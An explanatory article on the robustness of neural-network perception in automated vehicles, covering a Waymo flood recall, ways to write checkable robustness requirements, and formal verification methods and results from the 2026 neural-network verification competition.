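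A flood is a stressful environmental condition, but whether this was a failure of robustness depends on which component is being judged. Hazard detection worked, while the driving system as a whole did not. Waymo's recall report does not explain why the car kept going. It may have misjudged the depth, or it may have lacked a rule requiring it to stop, which would be a problem of requirements.

The size of the recall shows that the same error can also occur in many cars at once. Some human drivers who reach a flooded road turn back, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake, so one storm over a city could endanger many of them on the same afternoon.

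On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars off fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. It also temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics (2026). Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report on 6 May. The interim measure made the cars safer by narrowing their operating conditions, but it did not change how the software would respond if a car encountered a flood anyway.

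## How can a robustness requirement be written so that it can be checked?

Nobody can verify the requirement "The detector shall work in bad weather", because it doesn't define bad weather. One tester could record a pass after the detector finds every deer in drizzle, while another could record a failure in a blizzard, and neither would have made a mistake. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) points out that without requirements, any behaviour of a perception system is acceptable and testers have nothing to check.

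Requirements for learned components are unusually hard to write precisely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) notes that engineers turn to machine learning because they cannot write clear requirements for a task such as recognising a car. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) calls "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept. It cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. The French white paper by Delseny and colleagues lists "specifiability" and robustness as separate challenges.

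However, a robustness requirement can be written without a complete definition of a deer. It can take performance in good conditions as the baseline and limit how far it may fall as conditions deteriorate.

### Conditions, severity, loss, unit and confidence

A checkable requirement must state the conditions and how severe they may be. For example, a tester can measure "fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres", but "fog" alone is too vague. Kuwajima and colleagues would also state how common each condition is. Their example assumes 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and gives each its own table of required performance. If the car spends half its time in rain after it goes on sale, rather than the assumed 30%, engineers can see that their assumptions no longer hold.

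The permitted loss of performance depends on how dangerous a mistake would be. Shahbeigi and Hawkins observe that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty motorway than on a busy one, so permitting the same loss of performance on all roads would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

The result of a check also depends on whether the requirement counts images, objects or whole encounters. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, uses more than one unit. The system may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and 99% of runs of five consecutive images must contain at most one miss of a pedestrian within 80 metres. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 7% of images at all these distances fails the limit for runs if its misses are independent, because about 4% of runs then contain two or more, but it passes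 if the misses are spaced so that no run contains two.

The 2022 paper on formalising requirements gives a similar example, in which a perception system must classify an object correctly in at least four of five frames. Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg before the fatal crash in Tempe. Such a test could have revealed this problem before the software was used on public roads.

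Confidence is how sure engineers must be, based on the evidence, that the true error rate is within the limit. High confidence requires a lot of test data. For the aircraft sign detector described earlier, Pai calculates that engineers would need 26,393 independent images to estimate the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong.

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these elements in a template with blanks for the context, condition, metric, threshold, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence. For a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane, the paper requires that the error in the car's estimated sideways position not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A conventional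 requirement would only oblige the detector to report lane positions whenever the markings are visible.

The SMIRK team adapted its thresholds from earlier publications and checked that its system could reach them. This makes the requirements checkable, but it does not show that a car that meets them is safe enough.

### Working back from the accident rate

The numbers in a requirement can be derived from the accident rate that society tolerates. To use invented figures for the animal detector, suppose collisions with animals must stay below 1 in 10 million hours of driving, and a car meets an animal once every 1,000 hours. There are then 10,000 encounters in 10 million hours. If every missed animal ends in a collision, the detector must miss fewer than 1 in 10,000.

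A mediocre detector can apparently meet this limit, strict as it sounds. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each animal while there is still time to brake, and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. A detector that misses the animal in 40% of images, independently each time, misses all ten with a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, which just about meets the limit.

Now suppose that 1% of encounters happen in fog, and that in half of those the fog makes the detector fail on every image. The detector then misses 0.5% of all encounters, fifty times the limit. But its average miss rate per image rises only from 40% to 40.3%, so it would still meet a requirement that capped the average at 41%.

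The engineers therefore need a separate limit for fog. If they allot half of the permitted misses to fog, the detector may miss 1 fog encounter in 200 and 1 in 20,000 of the others. The fog requirement might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Element | Illustrative requirement for the animal detector |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Daytime fog on roads with a speed limit of up to 80 km/h |
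| Severity | Visibility of 100 to 200 metres; thicker fog is outside the operating conditions |
| Permitted loss | At most 1 miss in 200, compared with 1 in 20,000 outside fog |
| Unit counted | An encounter with one animal, which counts as a miss if the detector does not report the animal in time for the car to stop |
| Confidence | 95% |

Pai works through a real case for the aircraft that warns its crew of no-entry signs. Under the safety assessment, the warning may fail once in 1,000 flight hours. Based on an analysis of the possible causes, the network's share of this allowance is 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, since a flight encounters two signs on average. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of twelve images, so the warning fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Assuming that the images are independent, Pai calculates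 that the network can miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images and still meet the target, and sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, because they show the same scene moments apart, but argues that the calculation only sets the limit and that engineers must check the finished system on realistic sequences. This works if they check the limit per sign as well as the limit per image. A network that missed every image on one run in ten because of fog, and none on the other runs, would miss 10% of images, which the per-image limit permits. But it would also miss 10% of the signs, which is 500 times the target.

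Pai leaves a specific robustness limit to future work, but suggests dividing the permitted 12.4% between failures caused by abnormal inputs and all other failures. The reasoning is that if a network fails on abnormal inputs, its engineers defined the operating conditions too narrowly.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) offer a more general procedure, ISCaP, in *The missing link*. The team, from the University of Waterloo and DENSO, included the three engineers whose analysis had ranked requirements and robustness joint first. To use ISCaP, engineers list the situations in which a perception error could cause a crash and work out which sequence of errors it would take. For each situation, they multiply how often it arises by the probability that the sequence of errors then occurs and the probability that the sequence ends in a crash. Conditions such as rain or a crowded street affect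 the probability of errors, so the engineers calculate that probability separately for each condition.

Salay and colleagues tried this on one situation, a stopped car ahead, with a detector that uses lidar. At a top speed of 40 km/h, the car would crash if it stopped braking for about half a second, or five frames, at the worst moment. The tracking software drops a car only after nine consecutive misses, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these figures to 6.7% and 11%. As a result, crowded scenes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the calculated risk, although they made up about 4% of the driving. Much of that risk comes from the larger margin for crowded scenes, which had few test frames.

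The final figure was an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a crash per frame. At ten frames a second, that amounts to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every encounter with 14 or more missed frames as a crash. Salay and colleagues did not present it as an acceptable rate.

The bound is optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the detector misses each frame independently. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one in every 1,000 stopped cars, those cars alone would produce dangerous sequences at ten times the calculated rate. The test images also came from clear summer days in and around Karlsruhe, so the trial did not test performance in bad weather, although the procedure can account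 for it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since applied the template, with the same count of 14 frames, to a camera-based detector.

Even a careful derivation can depend on a judgement. In the lane-keeping case, Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a recall above 0.910 and a precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995 from a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour. In an intermediate step, a model in which errors tend to persist from frame to frame required an accuracy of at least 0.973, but they chose 0.889, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of validation. The lower figure may be reasonable, but nobody could recalculate it from the failure probability.

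### Listing what can go wrong with a camera

The accident-rate method needs a list of conditions, and in these examples engineers simply thought of fog or crowds. A separate paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a systematic way to compile the list for a car's camera.

The method starts with an existing catalogue of thirty "noise factors" in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment, and interaction with the rest of the vehicle. Sensor and safety experts discard factors that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, since these do not alter the images. They give each remaining factor two or three states. For example, scratching on a lens may be insignificant, low or high. They also note which factors occur together, as when an impact knocks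 the camera out of position.

The next step is to generate every combination of states within each group. Each combination becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. For example, the detector might have to find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead and locate them correctly when the camera is misplaced and the lens is partly obstructed.

The paper's example has 22 factors and produces grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, 252 in all. Excluding combinations that cannot occur shrinks only the grid for use, from 144 combinations to 108.

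Each grid combines factors from only one group. No grid includes a scratched lens in low light, because scratches are in the use group and low light is in the environment group. Combining all five grids would include that case but produce about 80.6 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave for future work the question of which situations matter most.

A more basic problem is that the definitions of severity depend on the detector. In the paper's example, "low" scratching is what the network can tolerate and "high" scratching is what impairs detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians reliably despite high scratching would contradict itself. Engineers would need an independent measure, such as the share of the lens that the scratches cover.

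This position paper does not apply the method to a detector. It assumes the expert consultation for illustration, and its sample requirement does not specify a permitted miss rate. The table focuses on the camera, so it includes extreme temperatures and low light but not fog, rain or snow. The method is best seen as a source of conditions for a calculation like that of Salay and colleagues, once someone has estimated how often each condition occurs.

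### What a person can still see

Human eyesight can provide a measure of an image change's severity that does not depend on the detector. Hu and colleagues start from the principle that if a change does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's either.

They chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness, with the help of a published checklist of 1,470 hazards to computer vision. For each altered image, a formula based on standard measures of image quality scores how much visible information was lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). This score is more informative than the image-editing software's setting, because the same setting can have opposite effects. For example, brightening makes a dark photograph easier to read but makes a bright one harder to read.

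About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 0.2 seconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the score at which people became significantly less accurate than on the original images, which was 0.84 for frost. The network must therefore be at least as accurate on images with a frost score of no more than 0.84 as it is on the original images.

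Under a companion requirement for consistency, the network must keep its original answer at frost scores of up to 0.91 as often as it does when the frost is barely visible. Engineers can check this without knowing the correct answers, so they can use unlabelled images.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 existing networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The networks' developers had not trained them for this range of changes, and the accuracy requirement permits no loss of accuracy. The losses ranged from about 0.1 to 8 percentage points. An engineer might well accept the smaller ones, but the method offers no way to decide because it does not connect a loss of accuracy to a number of collisions.

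The limits also do not transfer well. The limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84 on a collection of small, low-resolution images, so a car maker would need new human data for a camera with a different picture quality. Hu and colleagues also tested only whether people could recognise cars, and they sampled the settings for each change evenly, although a car in Spain will meet much less frost than one in Norway.

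A standard based on human performance can be too low as well as too high. If fog hides a deer from people, the method does not require the detector to find it, and the car may hit the deer. This matters most in a driverless car, where the maker cannot argue that the system merely assists a driver who could not see the deer either.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), including five of the six researchers behind this method, repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They tested 7,718 people and 21 networks on 14 kinds of image change, with 16 types of object. No network matched human accuracy over the full range of severity, and the gap was largest for blur. However, the three best networks outperformed people under one kind of noise once the score exceeded 0.85. People coped equally well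 with two kinds of noise that look alike, but most networks did better with one than the other. A requirement that mentions only "noise" is therefore too vague for a network, even if it seems clear to a person. The score works only for changes to pixel values, so it cannot be used to set a limit for a tilted camera, for example.

Networks have since caught up with humans on at least some tests. *LAION-C* (2025) used six newly designed kinds of distortion and found that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. If that holds for road scenes, a good network will be able to meet a requirement set at human performance, but that requirement may be lower than what the technology can achieve.

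### Conditions that nobody listed

Each of these methods covers only the conditions somebody thought to include. Engineers can write precise requirements for fog, frost and scratched lenses, but the car may still drive into smoke from a burning field. New surroundings add more conditions, as Saeeda and Abraham found. Shahbeigi and Hawkins accept that a complete specification is impractical and recommend a partial one, supplemented by monitoring while the system is in use.

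Salay and colleagues reply more quantitatively by setting aside part of the permitted risk for situations that the list does not cover. To estimate the size of this reserve, they point to a US catalogue of the situations that precede crashes, which accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. The remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the reserve. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful because networks make mistakes that people do not. The catalogue also describes traffic situations, so it is of little use for judging whether a list of visual conditions is complete.

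Another option is to limit the error itself instead of listing its causes. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which set bounds on what a perception component may report. For the animal detector, a contract might require the reported distance to be within five metres of the true one, whatever the weather. Engineers can calculate from the braking distance whether the car could tolerate an error of that size. They would still need a list of conditions for testing, to find out when the detector stays within the bound.

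A reserve makes the gap in the list visible, but the detector may still fail in the conditions the list leaves out. Suppose the list for the animal detector covered 99.4% of encounters and the detector missed every animal in the remaining 0.6%. Its miss rate would be 60 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The specification could also require the car to recognise unfamiliar conditions and slow down or hand over control. Even if the engineers allotted all the permitted misses to these encounters, the car would have to do so in time in 59 out of 60 of them.

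## What can be proved about a neural network's robustness?

Testing a detector on a thousand foggy photographs shows only how it handled those photographs. A mathematical proof can cover every image in a region, including images no camera has taken, so it could show that a failure is impossible there. But current tools can handle only regions far smaller than "fog with a visibility of 100 to 200 metres". Most of these regions consist of one photograph and the images that differ from it by amounts too small to see.

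### Local robustness as a formula

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give the usual definition of local robustness:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is any altered version of it, f(x) is the network's list of class scores, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The expression ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the distance between the two images, ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed, and the arrow means "implies". The formula means that no alteration of size ε or less changes the network's answer.

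The small p sets the distance measure. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single number in the image. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel can count the same as tiny changes to all of them.

Researchers usually choose a very small ε. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. Setting ε to 1/255 lets every number rise or fall by one level. Even this region can contain 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits, so nobody could test them all.

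The formula does not require the network's answer to be correct, so a network that misses the deer in x and in every image near x satisfies it. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, a mathematical guarantee of robustness around the image.

To prove that a network is robust across a region of inputs, a verification tool checks the margin between the score of the network's original answer and the score of each alternative. If every margin stays positive throughout the region, the answer cannot change. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a tool sound if every property it confirms is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound tool can report that a fragile network is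 robust, whereas an incomplete one sometimes reaches no verdict.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each may move up or down by up to 0.1. Its two hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The score is the second unit minus 2.2 times the first, and it must stay positive. At the original inputs, the units are 0.2 and 1.0, so the score is 0.56.

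The simplest way to bound the score is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first input lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.5. The first unit therefore lies between 0 and 0.4, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest score appears to be 0.8 − 2.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. Since this is negative, the calculation does not prove that the score stays positive.

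The property does hold, however. The second unit can be 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.5, and the first can be 0.4 only if x₁ is 0.7, so interval arithmetic has combined two worst cases that cannot occur together. A better method tracks the inputs the two units share. Throughout this region x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, so the first unit always passes on its sum unchanged, and the score equals (x₁ + x₂) − 2.2(x₁ − x₂), or 3.2x₂ − 1.2x₁. Its minimum is 0.12, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, so the score is always positive and the property is proved.

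Tools apply the same idea to large networks by carrying such formulas forward from layer to layer, a technique called bound propagation. Bounding a unit's output is harder when its sum can be either positive or negative within the region, because the range then includes the ReLU's bend at zero. The tool encloses the bend between two straight lines, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser. This looseness tends to build up over many layers until the lower bound is negative and the tool can't prove robustness.

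It can recover by dividing the problem, a strategy called branch and bound. In the small example, even interval arithmetic succeeds if we cut the range of x₁ in half. With x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.8 − 2.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. With x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.9 − 2.2 × 0.4 = 0.02. Both are positive, so the property holds in the whole region. In large networks, tools often split on a hidden unit instead of an input, treating the cases "sum positive" and "sum negative" separately. They keep splitting until they have proved every piece, found a counterexample or run out of time.

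### Exact solving and the aircraft networks

An exact solver is designed to settle every case. Once it fixes which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula, whose minimum is easy to find. But a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers rule out large groups of patterns at once, but no known method does so quickly for every network.

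There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(b − a − c) equals 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such unit per condition, plus two per variable to force the inputs to be 0 or 1, has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

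A tool that could quickly decide whether any given ReLU network has a counterexample could therefore quickly solve all such puzzles. These puzzles are NP-complete, so a fast method for them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Finding counterexamples for ReLU networks is also NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and many networks of practical interest are manageable.

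In the best-known early success, Guy Katz and colleagues used an exact solver called Reluplex in 2017 to check 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. A typical property was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

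Such a property is much closer to a real safety requirement than a certificate for one photograph. The inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances, angles and speeds, and the proof covers the whole range. This isn't possible with images, because no comparable range of pixel values corresponds to pictures of a deer.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination, and the leading tool often needed about two seconds. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each network has only 300 units, so these results do not show that exact answers are possible for networks that process camera images.

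### Certificates from slopes and from noise

A certificate can also come from a limit on how steeply the score can change. The Lipschitz constant K of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that if an input x has score f(x), no change to x smaller than |f(x)|/K can bring the score to zero.

In the small network, the first layer magnifies a change by at most √2, or about 1.41, and the last step by at most √(1² + 2.2²), or about 2.42. ReLU never magnifies a change. Multiplying the two factors gives K = 3.42, so the answer is safe within a straight-line distance of 0.56/3.42, or about 0.16.

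The multiplication gives the exact answer here because the first layer stretches all directions equally. Layers of ordinary networks stretch some directions much more than others, and the most stretched direction of one layer rarely lines up with that of the next. The product is then far too high, which makes the certified distance too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build networks from orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. Once K is known, a certificate requires little more than running the network once, so a car could compute one for every image as it drives.

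Randomised smoothing works with almost any network because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the image changes slightly, the old and new distributions of noisy copies largely overlap, so the share of copies that get each answer cannot change much.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, above one half, then the winner is guaranteed to stay the same within a straight-line distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) of the original input. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

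Nobody can run the network on infinitely many noisy copies, so p is an estimate and the guarantee is probabilistic. Hu and colleagues report that existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, but need thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. They consider even that error rate too high where guarantees must be absolute. Safety engineers routinely accept small probabilities of failure, so this objection is weaker for cars than for defences against attackers. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. A car that processed ten images a second, with 10,000 copies of each, would have to run its network 100,000 times a second. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so a car that ran the network once on the plain image would not have the guarantee.

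### Training networks to be provable

Certified training, which most networks have not had, makes a network's robustness easier to prove. Engineers compute bounds on the network's outputs for a region around each training image, then adjust the weights to keep the worst case in that region correct. This makes the network more robust and its bounds tighter, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to two brightness levels that classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and is certified as robust on 66.0%. A network trained for changes of up to eight levels classifies 57.2% correctly and is certified on 35.5%.

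LipNeXt extends Lipschitz certificates to much larger networks. Most earlier networks of this type had up to 32 million weights, and making them larger helped little. Training was a bottleneck because an ordinary update leaves an orthogonal layer no longer orthogonal, and correcting this takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead apply each update as a rotation, which keeps the layer orthogonal. Because the rotations are small, they can be approximated with little computation. The approximation errors accumulate, so the researchers reset each layer to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the training data. They also replace the usual image filters with shifts that move parts of the signal by one position, since these preserve distances too.

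Their largest network has two billion weights. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is correct on 41.0% of test images and certified on 22.4% within a straight-line distance of 1. The comparable earlier network was correct on 18.8% and certified on 14.2%. In a smaller experiment with 400 classes, widening the layers kept improving certified accuracy, but increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not. This is progress, but a car maker could not use a network that misclassifies 59% of unaltered photographs. Ordinary networks now classify well over 80% of ImageNet correctly.

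Comparisons of this kind also depend on the random numbers that start each training run. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed and stopping each at about 99.4% accuracy. They tried to certify 100 images per network. At one size of change to the images, they certified an average of 54.3% per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

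They repeated this with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, and found a standard deviation of up to 11.8 points. A network that did well on half of the Mars images often did no better than the others on the remaining half, so picking the best seed is not a reliable fix. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. None reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points.

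The result does not prove that those improvements were luck. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas the surveyed papers mostly used special training or designs, which may vary less. They also chose sizes of change at which certification goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, where small differences between networks have a large effect. They counted an image as uncertified if the tool had no proof after five minutes, so some of the spread may reflect differences in how hard the networks are to analyse. Still, a certificate applies to only one set of weights, so a car maker that retrains its detector, even on the same images, has to verify it again.

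### What the tools could solve in 2026

The verification competition compares tools on the same networks and properties, with the same time limits. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 3,373 tasks, and a tool solved a task by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

α,β-CROWN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, came first and solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two people at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%. Like the winner, the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

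The overall share hides large differences between tasks. These are α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 24 groups:

| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of YOLO, an object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
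| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks with certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet-16, the largest network, with 138 million weights, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, but their calculations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. The results also depend on how the tasks were chosen. The people who proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks removed cases that a simple method could already prove, and the winning tool had previously failed to solve 18 of the 60 certified-training tasks in 1,000 seconds each. An engineer therefore cannot use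 the percentages to predict how often a tool would succeed on a new network.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest to a car's task, and no tool proved any of their properties. Two of the three networks classified more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but in 36 of the 45 tasks α,β-CROWN found a small input change that altered the answer. Each counterexample is useful because it shows engineers a definite weakness.

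The YOLO tasks come closest to the animal detector. The property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep finding the same object with enough confidence under any small change to the picture. The pictures measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and the researchers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The 66 proofs show that tools can handle this kind of problem, though not yet at the size a car needs.

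The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or the answer is known in advance. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. The proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples from that group, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks, which is a reason for caution about its transformer proofs. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

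### The network in the proof and the network in the car

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The computer in a car rounds after every step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. A computer that uses 64-bit floating-point numbers and rounds down gets 0 if it works from left to right, because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, so the order can change between machines and even between runs.

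Szász and colleagues showed that differences between exact arithmetic and the arithmetic a network runs on can completely invalidate a robustness proof. They built networks with hidden parts that detect the precision or order of the calculations and change the network's behaviour accordingly. These networks were robust in exact arithmetic but not when run, and they fooled every tool the researchers tested. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still describe the exact network instead of the one that runs.

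These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In a network trained without sabotage, rounding usually shifts the scores very little, so a margin of 0.12 would normally hold, but a margin of 0.0000001 might not. Engineers who train their own detector can require a margin well above the rounding error. A company that buys a network from a supplier has more reason to worry about sabotage. Szász and colleagues suggest a possible solution in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

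The competition also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it without either being penalised. In 2026, they required a counterexample's input to lie strictly within the region. If the network's output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

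### From pixel changes to fog and moving cameras

Fog changes an image far more than these certificates allow. Suppose light fog brightens every colour value by a tenth of the full range. In an image of 150,528 values, the size VGGNet-16 uses, the straight-line distance between the clear and foggy images is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, while the larger of LipNeXt's two certified distances is 1. The largest change to any single value is about 25 brightness levels, compared with one to eight in the certified-training networks. An image of another road is even further from the original, because almost every pixel is different.

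Enlarging ε would not solve this. A region big enough to contain the foggy image would also contain images in which the deer has disappeared, and a good detector should not give the same answer for all of them. The region has to be defined by how the real change, in this case fog, alters the image.

One group of competition tasks does this for camera movement. Its designers scanned indoor scenes in three dimensions so they could calculate the picture from any camera position. For a small range of positions, they recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel and asked the tools to prove that the network recognises the object throughout. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found six counterexamples. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, much less than a car's camera moves when the car crosses a bump.

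A more promising approach puts a generator network in front of the network under test. The generator turns a few numbers into a picture, and the tool treats the two networks as one. The problem then has only a few inputs, much like ACAS Xu, instead of thousands of pixels. In one group of tasks, the generator produces a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for other variations in the scene. The property to prove is that the network under test estimates the distance correctly. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 tasks, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

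The proof then covers only pictures the generator can produce. If the generator's rainy streets lack the reflections of real ones, a proof covering its full range of rain is only weak evidence that the network is robust in real rain. Engineers would need separate evidence that the generated pictures resemble what the camera records, and only tests with real images can provide it.

Fog might suit this treatment. In a simple model, each colour value v becomes t × v + (1 − t) × a, where a is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of light that gets through. As t falls from 1 to 0.5, the picture moves along a straight line, and a tool could try to verify the whole line even though its end is far from the original picture. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the model would also need the distance to everything in the scene. None of the tasks that Ladner and colleagues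 describe covers fog or rain.

Proofs cover more realistic disturbances when the inputs come from simpler sensors. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties let two to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, enough to represent a faulty sensor. Seven tools solved all 62 tasks in this group, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

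### Whole control loops

The effect of a wrong output depends on what the vehicle does next, so some researchers try to verify the entire loop, in which the network chooses an action, the action changes the vehicle's position and speed, and the network receives the new state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of verifying this loop.

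Forward analysis starts from all permitted starting states and calculates every state the system could reach after one step, two steps and so on. The system is safe if none of these states is unsafe and the vehicle reaches its goal. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and calculates which states could lead to them. If none of those earlier states is a permitted starting state, the system cannot reach an unsafe state within the number of steps considered.

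Each calculated set has to be somewhat too large to be sure of including everything, and the excess can grow from step to step until the set touches an unsafe state that the real system would never reach. More precise calculations avoid this but take much longer, and the computing time rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the system. Akinwande and colleagues combine the two directions to limit these problems, and report that their algorithms significantly outperform earlier ones.

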